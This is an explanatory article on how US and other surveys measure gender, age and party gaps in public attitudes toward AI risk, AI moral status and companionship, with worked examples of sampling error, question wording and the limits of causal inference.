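# Demographic divides in public attitudes toward AI risk and AI moral status

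## What the surveys ask and how to read a gap

Public attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) differ between women and men, younger and older people, religious and nonreligious people, and supporters of different political parties. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone poll of 1,397 US adults, 44% of women said they were very concerned about AI, compared with 32% of men. A gap is the difference between two groups' average answers to the same question, in this case 12 percentage points.

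To interpret a gap like this one, a reader needs to know what the pollster asked, who answered, and how many respondents each figure is based on. The country also matters, because much of the research concerns the United States. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that 28.3% covered the US, about three times as many as covered Germany, the next most studied country.

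### Danger, moral status and companionship

Some surveys ask about AI risk, meaning the harm that people expect from AI. The term covers harms as different as job loss, computer hacking and humans losing control of powerful systems, so a figure for "AI risk" means little unless it specifies the harm. In an October 2026 poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73% of US adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The gap between parties also depends on the harm. Majorities of both parties rated the hacking risk high, but 66% of Democrats and only 36% of Republicans did so for growing economic inequality.

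Other surveys ask whether an AI system could have moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake and can be wronged. Kicking a dog, for example, wrongs the dog itself and not only its owner. Researchers often approach this question by asking about subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel from one's own point of view. But people's views on whether AI systems have experiences don't always match their views on how to treat them. A respondent can expect future AI systems to feel pain and still refuse them legal rights, or can favor rules against cruelty to AI systems as a precaution while doubting that any of them feels anything.

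Pollsters also ask about AI companions, the AI systems that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, 5% of US adults said they had used AI tools for companionship. That figure does not measure how many people disapprove of others doing so, and some users may not have admitted it to a live interviewer.

A person's view of AI's dangers does not determine their view of its moral status or of AI companions. Someone may fear AI because it might become a being with interests of its own, and someone else may enjoy an AI companion while expecting AI to destroy jobs. Imprecise terms in research can hide such differences. Biały and colleagues found that studies often use "perception," "attitude," "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although a person can use a system without trusting it.

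### Who answers

In a probability sample, the pollster recruits respondents at random from the whole population. Quinnipiac's interviewers did this by dialing random landline and cell phone numbers. Other pollsters write to random home addresses and invite people to join a standing panel that answers surveys online. Pew Research Center runs one such panel, and its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports the June 2026 answers of 3,488 members.

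In an opt-in panel, respondents sign up for surveys themselves, often in return for small payments. These panels are fast and cheap, and academic researchers rely on them heavily. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI systems could have feelings, recruited 825 members of the US public through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. Prolific filled quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The survey also reached 582 AI researchers by email, but these were only 6.2% of those who received the invitation, and researchers interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

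No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If adults under 30 make up 10% of respondents and 20% of the population, each of their answers counts twice. The polling firm YouGov weighted its May 2026 survey of 2,064 adults by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote (CBS News, 2026). Weighting corrects only for the traits in the formula. If young people who join a panel like technology more than those who don't, counting their answers twice doubles the distortion.

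In 2021 Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults in six samples, three from probability panels and three from opt-in sources, and weighted all six the same way. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares the results with 28 known figures, mostly from government data. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults aged 18 to 29 the average errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points, so error alone could produce an apparent age gap in an opt-in poll as large as the gender gap Quinnipiac found.

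Much of this error comes from people who click through a survey for the reward. In the opt-in samples, 15% of those who gave their age as 18 to 29 answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability panels. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that 20% of adults under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its own panel the same question.

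Probability panels also have faults. All three overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point of actual turnout. People who accept a mailed invitation to join a panel seem unusually civic-minded. A newer worry about online surveys is that language models are writing some of the answers, though Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, argue that the warnings are exaggerated.

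For attitudes toward AI, the most direct test comes from the team that runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a US series on how people regard AI systems that might have feelings. In late 2024 the team put the same questions to 1,099 US adults from Ipsos and other commercial panels and to 1,510 from Prolific, using Prolific's "representative sample" setting. On Prolific, 36% of respondents had no religion, compared with 22% in the Ipsos group. Prolific respondents were also more liberal, despite the quota for political affiliation. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), they averaged 2.83 and the Ipsos group averaged 3.14. And 64% of Prolific respondents had had a conversation with a robot or an AI system, compared with 29% of the Ipsos group.

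The two groups' answers also differed, on 82% of the items. In the Ipsos group, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% of the Prolific group. Prolific respondents also expressed less moral concern for AI systems and saw less threat from them. The AIMS team tried to adjust for the mismatch between the groups using traits that included age, sex, income, politics and contact with AI, but together these traits accounted for about 4% of the difference in moral concern.

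Both groups came from quota sampling rather than random sampling, so comparing them cannot show which figures are right. Ipsos also runs a randomly recruited panel, which supplied the ABC News poll, but the AIMS team did not use it. The Ipsos group matched census figures more closely. If its figures are more accurate, surveys that recruit through Prolific understate both Americans' moral concern about AI and their fear of it.

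Even a perfect US sample can't show what people in other countries think. *Conditional Values* (2026) analyzes provisional data from the World Values Survey, which includes a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 people in 24 countries who gave a view, 57% chose "good." In the ABC News poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society. The questions differ, and the 24 countries do not represent the world, but pessimism about AI is clearly not universal.

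### What wording does to the answer

Max Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent US surveys, excluding opt-in polls, to see how much the wording matters. They were the Pew, Quinnipiac and ABC News surveys, the poll behind Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and the summer wave in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a results report that the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center published in August.

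| Survey, 2026 | What respondents judged | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |
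| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, which Roser rightly treats as the solid result. The ratio is nearly six to one in Pew's survey and less than two to one where the pollster offered no middle answer. Gallup and Quinnipiac asked similar questions about harm and good, but only Gallup offered an "equal" option. Gallup found 9% positive and 39% negative, while Quinnipiac found 34% and 55%. The surveys differ in other ways, including the month and whether they were conducted by telephone, but the pattern suggests that mild optimists choose a middle answer more readily than mild pessimists do.

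A question can also force a choice that people would not otherwise make. Pew asks whether excitement or concern is stronger. When Quinnipiac University asked about each feeling separately, 35% of adults were at least somewhat excited and 80% at least somewhat concerned. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% felt both.

The size of a gap depends on which answers the analyst counts. Quinnipiac offered four, from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all." Democrats lead Republicans by 21 points among those who are "very concerned" (49% to 28%), but by only 11 points when "somewhat concerned" is included (89% to 78%). The gender gap hardly changes, going from 12 points to 14. Headlines usually report only one of the two measures.

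Wording has its largest effect on questions about the most extreme harm. In September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned about AI threatening human survival, yet a month later only 33% rated the risk of human extinction as high. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* used an open-ended question, asking 300 people on Prolific to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and 24% named AI or something like it. These questions measure concern, perceived likelihood and unprompted awareness, so a demographic gap on one may not appear on the others.

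Rewording a question between surveys can change the results in a way that looks like a change of opinion. In November 2021, Pew Research Center opened its question with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs," which it later shortened to "artificial intelligence (AI)." The share of people more concerned than excited was 37% under the old wording and 38% under the new wording in December 2022, so the edit probably had little effect. The share rose to 52% in the summer of 2023, with no change in the wording. Pew also rotates the order of the "excited" and "concerned" answers so that neither benefits from always being listed first.

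### Whether a gap is larger than chance

Two random samples from the same population will differ by chance. The margin of error measures this variation. In 95 of 100 samples, the estimate falls within the margin of the true figure. Pollsters usually publish one margin for the whole sample, but readers looking at answers split by party, age or gender need the margins for those much smaller groups.

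Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the earlier report of May 2026, serves as an example. It covers 1,330 adults who answered between February and March. Its design effect is 1.68, which means that weighting and the recruitment method make the results as uncertain as those of a simple random sample 1.68 times smaller. The 1,330 respondents are therefore worth about 792. For a share p in a group of n people, with design effect d, the formula is:

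margin = 1.96 × √(d × p(1 − p) / n)

The question was what impact AI will have on the US over the next 10 years. The margin of error is widest when p is 50%, where the formula gives the published 3.5 points for the full sample. The figures below apply the same design effect to each party group, which is an approximation.

| Group | Respondents | Worth, after design effect | Expect a negative impact | Margin at 50% |
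|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 646 | 385 | 47% | ±5.0 points |
| Republicans | 519 | 309 | 35% | ±5.6 points |
| Independents | 115 | 68 | 52% | ±11.8 points |

A gap between two groups reflects sampling error in both, but these errors partly cancel, so adding the two margins of error would overstate the uncertainty. The margin for the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares. For Democrats and Republicans that is about 7.5 points, and the observed gap of 12 points exceeds it. Independents look like the most pessimistic group, but their true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 64%. Their 5-point lead over Democrats would need to be about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance.

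Besides sampling error, the way respondents are grouped can change a gap. In its August report, the Annenberg Public Policy Center republished the same February–March answers but grouped the respondents differently. It counted people who had not answered the party question as independents and evidently reclassified some partisans too, since the number of Democrats rose by 8 and the number of Republicans fell by 9. The share of independents expecting a negative impact dropped from 52% to 42%, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank from 12 points to 7, just under the threshold.

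Claims that a gap has grown need even stronger evidence. Between two independent surveys of this size, the measured party gap would have to change by 10 or 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Comparing many subgroups also makes false positives more likely. At the 95% confidence level, about one in 20 comparisons between groups that don't actually differ will still show a difference, and a long report can contain hundreds of comparisons.

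### From a gap to a cause

A gap that remains after these checks still needs explaining. Women and men differ in their jobs, politics and use of AI, and any of these might produce the 12-point gap between them in Quinnipiac's poll. Researchers try to separate such influences with regression, which predicts each person's answer from several traits at once. It estimates how far women and men would differ if they had the same age, education and party.

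Regression results often take the form of an odds ratio, which is the odds of an answer in one group divided by the odds in another, with other measured factors held equal. The odds of a woman being very concerned are 44 to 56, or 0.79, and the odds for a man are 32 to 68, or 0.47, so the odds ratio is about 1.7 before any controls. Women are about 1.4 times as likely as men to be very concerned (44 divided by 32), and readers often confuse this figure with the odds ratio.

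Statistical controls cannot remove the influence of a trait that nobody measured, and they can also remove too much. If women worry more about AI partly because it threatens the jobs they tend to hold, controlling for occupation removes part of the gap the researcher set out to explain.

A survey experiment is better at identifying causes. Researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question or scenario. Half might read about an AI companion for a retiree who lives alone, and the other half about the same companion for a married man. Because the assignment is random, any difference in approval beyond sampling error comes from the scenario. Only 12.4% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed used this method, while nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys. Researchers can't randomly assign gender, age or religion, which limits what experiments can show about demographic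 gaps. But they can test whether a particular change, such as a mention of job losses, shifts one group's answers more than another's.

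## Gender: why women see more risk in AI than men

Women are more negative about AI than men in most surveys that compare them. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. The gap was wider for positive effects, which 11% of women and 22% of men expected. When asked about their own lives, women were 6 points more likely than men to expect a negative effect and 12 points less likely to expect a positive one. Much of what looks like greater fear among women is therefore a lower expectation of benefit.

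Researchers have proposed several explanations. Women may be less willing than men to take risks on an uncertain technology. They may have more to lose from it, particularly at work. They may also know AI less well and use it less. The best evidence on willingness to take risks and on jobs comes from a survey in the US and Canada.

### Risk orientation and risk exposure

Four of the five social scientists behind that survey had already found a gender gap in attitudes toward workplace automation and AI across ten advanced economies. *Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, January 2026) investigates why the gap exists, using the answers of 3,049 people whom YouGov surveyed through its opt-in panel in November 2023.

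Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the potential risks of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. The gap also appears in the researchers' chart, which adjusts for age group, education and country, so differences in age or schooling don't explain it.

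The difference of 0.49 points is 11% of the men's average. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026), which comes from Magistro's own university, misreported this as women being about 11% more likely than men to see AI's risks as outweighing its benefits. Euronews (2026) then repeated the error. In their abstract, the researchers write only that women perceive AI to be riskier.

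An average score doesn't show how many people hold a view. A half-point gap between women and men could come from a few women giving very high scores, or from most women scoring slightly higher than most men. Calculating how much more likely women are to hold a view requires the share of each group that holds it. In Pew's figures, 43% of women and 36% of men expect AI to harm society, so women are 19% more likely than men to expect harm.

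The 11% also depends on how the scale is numbered. If the same answers ran from 1 to 11, the women's average would be 9% higher than the men's. Both averages fall below 5, the middle of the scale, so women, on average, also leaned slightly against the statement that the risks are greater. The researchers found the gap roughly equal to the one in attitudes toward international trade, where women have long been more protectionist than men.

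The study's first explanation is risk orientation, a person's general willingness to gamble. Respondents chose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so the choice depends on how a person feels about uncertainty. Women took the guaranteed money more often than men did. Because the question isn't about AI, the answers can't simply restate people's opinions of AI. But a single choice is a crude measure of risk orientation. A person who is short of money has good reason to take the guaranteed $1,000 whatever their temperament, and women earn less than men on average.

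The second explanation is risk exposure, meaning how likely a person is to be harmed by AI. Nobody yet knows which workers AI will displace, so the researchers used education as a stand-in, assuming that people with a university degree can adapt more easily. They also checked the results against estimates of each occupation's exposure. Women's jobs were more exposed on average, largely because many women do administrative, clerical and service work.

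When the researchers combined the two measures, risk orientation explained more of the gender gap than exposure did. The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* reports that men and women who took the gamble rated AI's risks about the same, and that a clear gap appeared only among those who preferred the guaranteed money. Exposure also mattered. People without a degree saw more risk than graduates, but women saw more risk than men at the same level of education. Among risk-averse people, men's ratings varied somewhat more with exposure than women's did, which suggests that cautious women worry about AI even when their own jobs look fairly safe.

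Exposure may still help explain who is most hostile to AI. In a Fox News poll of US voters, 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavorable view of it, compared with 54% of all voters. But education alone can't explain why male and female graduates view AI differently.

### An experiment on job gains

The evidence so far is correlational. Researchers can't randomly assign people's willingness to take risks, but they can vary how risky a choice is. In a preregistered experiment, Borwein and colleagues asked respondents to read about a company considering generative AI. They randomly varied the chance that the technology would create more jobs than it eliminated at the company, from 100% down to 30%. Respondents then rated their support for the company's plan on a five-point scale.

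When a good outcome for jobs was guaranteed (100% odds), which no real company could promise, men and women supported the plan about equally. At 30% odds, women's support averaged 2.63 and men's 2.98, a gap of 0.35 points. Support fell among both as the odds worsened, but it fell further among women. Because the odds were randomly assigned, they caused these drops, so the gap in this scenario depended on the risk to jobs rather than on a fixed distaste for the technology.

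Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty," but the experiment doesn't quite establish that. The lottery question changed only the uncertainty, while the company scenario also changed the average outcome. A plan with a 30% chance of adding jobs is both less certain and worse than a guaranteed success, so women might have supported it less because they mind job losses more, whether their own or other people's. If uncertainty alone drove the gap, it should be widest near 50%, where the outcome is hardest to predict, and narrow again as job losses became almost certain. The researchers could not test this because the scenarios stopped at 30%. A cleaner test would compare two companies that expect to add the same number of jobs on average, one with a much wider range of possible outcomes.

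In the same experiment, women's support for government regulation rose as job gains became less certain, while men's barely changed, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*. A government gauging how much regulation the public would accept would therefore find that women's answers depend more than men's on what they expect to happen to jobs.

Borwein and colleagues also asked people to describe AI's benefits and risks in their own words. They used structural topic modeling, which sorts texts into themes by the words that tend to occur together, to estimate how common each theme was among men and women. Women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what the benefits were, and 2 to 3 points more likely to say they were unsure of any benefits or that there were none. Men more often mentioned efficiency, productivity, and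 advances in science and medicine. Both groups named job loss, loss of skills, and inequality among the main risks.

These answers fit Pew's finding that women and men differ most in the benefits they expect. They also raise a problem for the study's account, because someone may answer "I don't know" after having little contact with the technology, rather than because they dislike the odds.

### Whether women simply know AI less well

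Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, found that women reported more anxiety about AI than men did, used it less and felt they knew less about it. They suggest that gender stereotypes discourage women from acquiring technical skills, and that a shortage of role models adds to the feeling that the technology is not for them. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, similarly found that women were less familiar with AI tools and less persistent in using them (cited in Fortune, 2026).

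If unfamiliarity fully explained the gap in opinion, the gap should shrink as women take up AI. US women have done so quickly. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women told Pew they had used a chatbot. By February 2026, the figures were 50% and 47%, although Pew had changed the wording slightly and, in 2024, had asked only people who had heard of chatbots. The table shows these figures alongside others from the 2026 survey.

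| US adults, February 2026 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ever use an AI chatbot | 50% | 47% |
| Ever use ChatGPT | 44% | 44% |
| Ever use Gemini | 29% | 20% |
| Ever use Copilot | 22% | 13% |
| Use chatbots daily | 27% | 20% |
| Say chatbots help their productivity | 35% | 25% |
| Have heard a lot about AI | 55% | 41% |
| Think AI is advancing too quickly | 58% | 68% |

Men and women now use ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, in equal numbers, yet a 10-point gap remains on whether AI is moving too fast. So trying a chatbot does not by itself bring women's opinions into line with men's. Differences in use could still explain part of the gap, because men use chatbots more often, use more of them, and are more likely to find them useful. Regular use might build confidence in AI, but people who expect little benefit from AI might also use it less.

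More knowledge doesn't always mean less worry, either. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) measured awareness of AI's risks among 139 students and found that those studying computer science or data science were more aware than students in other fields. Men and women did not differ significantly, though men gave slightly higher average ratings for privacy, security and job displacement. With so few students, the study could have missed a small gender gap in either direction. A person can also know AI's risks well without opposing it, if they think the benefits are greater.

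### Worry and use in the United Kingdom

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026), a British study, also examines chatbot use and treats worry as a cause of low use. It uses a government survey, the Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker, which covered 4,225 UK adults in 2023 and 4,947 in 2024. Its index averages four yes/no items on whether a person saw AI as a risk to mental health, the climate and environment, data privacy, and jobs, so someone who named two risks scores 0.5. The mean was about 0.20, or less than one risk per person.

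In Stephany and Duszynski's main results, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. They report that this gap was wider among people who worried about AI's social effects, especially its effect on mental health. They interpret women's lower use as a reasonable response to real harms, which would mean that training courses alone won't close the gap.

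The paper's appendix gives the number of people who named each risk and the proportion of them who were women. The first two columns below show shares calculated from these figures. The last two columns show weekly personal use among the people who named each risk.

| Risk named, UK, 2024 | Women naming it | Men naming it | Weekly users among these women | Weekly users among these men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
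| Jobs | 40% | 36% | 12% | 19% |
| Data privacy | 23% | 26% | 12% | 21% |
| Mental health | 11% | 9% | 14% | 33% |
| Climate and environment | 8% | 9% | 19% | 28% |
| All respondents | | | 15% | 20% |

British women named jobs and mental health as worries more often than British men did, while men more often named privacy and climate. Averaged over the four items, the two groups' scores were nearly identical, at 0.20 each.

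The large gap among people concerned about mental health comes mainly from the men, who used AI far more than other men (33% against 20%). Women with this concern used it about as much as other women (14% against 15%). Heavy users may notice the psychological effects first, or these men may be younger. In either case, the figures don't show that fear for mental health keeps women away from AI. Women who named climate risks used AI more than the average woman. The clearest support for the paper's interpretation that concern about risk keeps women from using AI comes from jobs and privacy, where women who named the risk used AI about 3 points less than women overall.

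Some of the study's most striking numbers also come from small groups. The widest gap, 45.7 points, is among people who worried about mental health and rated their own understanding of AI highly. Only 490 respondents had the mental health worry, and the minimum size for reporting a combined group was 50 people. The study's appendix gives a different figure for the same gap, 48.9 points.

Stephany and Duszynski also trained random forests, models that combine many decision trees, to predict weekly AI use from digital literacy, education, occupation and the risk index. They trained separate models for men and women in three age groups. The risk index was the most useful predictor for women over 35 and the second most useful for younger women. But it also ranked first for men aged 36 to 50 and second for men over 50, so the contrast between the sexes is clear mainly among the young. The models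 scored between 0.61 and 0.70 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. A predictor's rank doesn't show whether worry raises or lowers use.

The tracker questioned different people each year, so it can't show whether a particular woman became more optimistic and then began to use AI. To approximate this, Stephany and Duszynski paired 2023 respondents with 2024 respondents of the same gender and similar age, education and occupation. They then selected the pairs in which the 2024 respondent was more optimistic about AI's effect on society, and repeated the procedure 100 times. Among women aged 18 to 35 in these pairs, personal use of AI rose from 14% in 2023 to 34% in 2024. Among young men it rose from 22% to 38%, but that rise could be due to chance. In pairs where the 2024 respondent instead claimed a better understanding of AI, young men's use rose from 19% to 46%. Young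 women's use rose from 18% to 31%, which could also be due to chance.

Matching, like statistical controls, can't account for traits that nobody measured. A woman whose employer introduced a good AI tool might become both more optimistic and a more frequent user, while her match from 2023 had no such employer. Causation can also run the other way, since some people become optimistic because they started using AI and liked it. Between the two years, weekly personal use rose from 10% to 15% of women and from 14% to 20% of men, so part of any increase would have happened without a change in attitude. The paper states that its comparison does not identify a cause.

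The study also doesn't show that optimism matters more to women than to men. Young women's use rose by 20 points and young men's by 16. Only one of these increases was statistically significant, but that doesn't make the 4-point difference between them significant, which would have to be tested directly. To learn whether reassurance about AI leads women to use it, researchers would need to follow the same people over time or, better, reassure a randomly chosen half of them.

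### Which harms the gap covers

Both studies are already dated, and both focus on ordinary harms, mainly to jobs. Pew's 2026 figures, which come from a probability sample, show that a gap still exists in the US and isn't a product of opt-in panels. Outside North America, the gap varies. In *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, a survey of 3,270 people in Germany, women averaged 73.6 on an AI anxiety scale and men 65.5, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small. *Beyond Positive Response Rates*, which compares acceptance of workplace AI across European countries, reports modest gender differences, with men slightly more positive.

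The gender gap also varies with the type of harm. *Gender Differences in Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Grutzik, 2025) analyzed an October 2025 poll of 803 Maryland adults. The table shows the share who were "very" concerned about each issue, among respondents who had heard at least a little about AI.

| Concern, Maryland, October 2025 | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replacing human jobs | 67% | 50% | 17 |
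| Education and critical thinking | 72% | 56% | 16 |
| Environmental impact of data centers | 63% | 51% | 12 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 54% | 43% | 11 |
| Fewer personal connections | 57% | 55% | 2 |
| Identity theft or impersonation | 84% | 82% | 2 |
| Misinformation and propaganda | 84% | 87% | −3 |

With roughly 400 people of each sex, a gap needs to be about 7 points to be distinguishable from chance, so only the top four rows show real differences. Almost everyone is very concerned about identity theft and misinformation, which leaves little room for a gap. These harms are also familiar from faked images and scam calls, while AI's effect on jobs and schools is still disputed. That pattern fits the idea that women and men differ when the outcome is uncertain, although it doesn't explain why they agree about personal connections.

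Even the gap on jobs does not appear in every study. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, which compares 1,151 men and women on nine kinds of anxiety about AI, found that men were slightly more anxious than women about being replaced at work (2.95 against 2.83). A woman might be strongly concerned about jobs in general without fearing for her own.

That study's questionnaire also measured fear of "cybernetic revolt," which is close to fear of losing control of AI. Women averaged 3.10 and men 2.95, a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time (p = 0.04), so one such result among nine comparisons is weak evidence. The UK tracker gives no more support for a gender gap, since about 28% of women and 29% of men named loss of human agency as a risk of AI, according to the same appendix figures.

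The most detailed comparison of men's and women's views on extinction risk dates from April 2023, when the research organization Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults through Prolific. A few weeks earlier, an open letter had called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Women supported a pause and a federal agency to regulate AI more than men did, and about one and a half times as many men as women opposed a pause. Yet women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. Asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, men leaned toward nuclear war and women toward climate change, and only 4% of all respondents chose AI.

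Women's support for a pause in 2023 therefore did not depend on a stronger belief in superhuman AI. The general gender gap does not show that women fear extinction more than men do, and people can support slowing AI down without expecting a catastrophe. The closest recent figure comes from Pew, which found that women were 10 points more likely than men to say AI is advancing too quickly. Those respondents could have had any harm in mind, from layoffs to loss of control.

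## Age: how young Americans came to distrust AI

Young adults were once the age group least concerned about AI in the United States. In November 2021, 31% of adults under 30 told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 25% were more excited than concerned. Among people 65 and older, 43% were more concerned and 11% more excited. This fit a familiar pattern, since younger adults usually adopt new technology first.

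The age gap in concern about AI had almost disappeared by June 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 59% of people 65 and older. Only 11% of adults under 30 were more excited than concerned.

### Concern by age since 2021

The table gives the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited. The last column is the oldest group's figure minus the youngest group's.

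| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | All adults | Oldest minus youngest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 37% | 12 |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 38% | 16 |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 52% | 19 |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 51% | 20 |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 50% | 9 |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 52% | 4 |

Nearly all of the national rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The overall figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, but only because opposite changes among age groups canceled out. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, who are now the only age group in which concern is not the majority view.

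Some of these changes could be due to chance. If 400 of the 3,488 people in the June survey were under 30, and weighting added as much uncertainty as it did in the Annenberg survey, the margin of error for young adults would be about 6 points in a single year and about 9 points for a change between two years. The 8-point rise from 2025 to 2026 would be within that margin, but the 16-point rise since 2024 would be well outside it.

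Young adults have caught up with older adults in concern about AI in daily life, and they are the most negative age group about its future effects. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pew's February 2026 survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of people 65 and older. Young adults were also the most likely to expect a negative effect on themselves (37%, compared with 28% to 30% in the other age groups).

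Part of that gap exists because older people were more often unsure how AI would affect society (21% of those 65 and older, compared with 8% of young adults). Among those with an opinion, 52% of young adults and 44% of the oldest group expected harm, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 8. Age groups barely differed on whether AI is advancing too quickly, with 61% to 65% of each saying that it is.

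### The NBC News and Quinnipiac polls

An NBC News poll (2026) became the best-known evidence of young people's hostility to AI. Between February 27 and March 3, pollsters interviewed 1,000 registered voters, mostly by cell phone, about their feelings toward AI and various people, institutions and countries. AI drew 26% positive and 46% negative ratings, a net rating of −20. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which carries out deportations, scored −18, and the Democratic Party scored −22.

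The Washington Times (2026) reports AI ratings of −44 among men aged 18 to 34, −41 among women of the same age, and +2 among men over 50. Voters aged 18 to 34 made up a quarter of the sample, so each young group had only about 125 people, and the 3-point difference between them is too small to be meaningful. The comparison with men over 50 also mixes age with gender, because it sets young people of both sexes against older men only, and men view AI more favorably than women overall. A fairer comparison is with everyone aged 35 or over. If a quarter of the sample averaged between −41 and −44, the rest must have averaged about −12 to produce the overall −20. That leaves an age gap of about 30 points, which is still very large.

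Older men still viewed AI more favorably than Americans overall in an early October survey reported in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). Americans overall were split 46% favorable to 45% unfavorable, compared with 42% to 51% a month earlier. Fox News asked voters how AI would affect various areas of life. In every area, more voters under 30 expected harm than help. The same was true of voters 65 and older, except on the country's global competitiveness.

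Quinnipiac University grouped the respondents to its March 2026 poll by generation.

| | Gen Z | Millennials | Gen X | Baby boomers | Silent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born | 1997–2008 | 1981–1996 | 1965–1980 | 1946–1964 | 1928–1945 |
| Expect AI to reduce job opportunities | 81% | 71% | 67% | 66% | 57% |
| Very concerned about AI | 35% | 39% | 36% | 39% | 31% |
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 35% | 41% | 36% | 34% | 20% |
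| Oppose military use of AI in surveillance | 58% | 49% | 37% | 36% | 29% |

Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs, 10 points ahead of millennials, but was no more concerned about AI in general than older generations. It also stood out in its opposition to military uses, opposing letting the military use AI to select targets by 69% to 24%, while the Silent Generation favored it by 47% to 32%. Young people's distrust seems to be about particular uses and consequences of AI, which a general question about concern can miss.

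### Age, cohort and period effects

Headlines about these polls often describe a generation turning against AI. That is one of several possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

An age effect depends on a person's stage of life. If people grow warier of new technology as they get older, each generation will be warier at 60 than it was at 25. A cohort effect is shared by people born in the same years and lasts as they age. People who first used chatbots at school, for instance, might keep the same view of them for life. A period effect comes from events that affect everyone at about the same time, such as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

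A single poll can't separate age from cohort, because everyone who is 25 in 2026 was born in 2000 or 2001. Repeated cross-sections, in which pollsters put the same question to a new sample each year, help but can't fully separate age, cohort and period effects, because a person's age and birth year add up to the survey year. Suppose concern rises by one point a year at every age. That could be a period effect of one point a year, or an age effect of one point per year of life combined with a cohort effect of one point per year of birth. Both explanations fit every survey equally well, so no amount of this kind of data can show which is right.

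In general, if a model predicts concern as

concern = a × age + p × survey year + c × birth year

then adding any number to a and c, and subtracting the same number from p, leaves all its predictions unchanged. The ambiguity affects only steady trends, though. Sudden jumps, and moments when one group breaks away from the others, can still be informative, and Pew Research Center's series has both.

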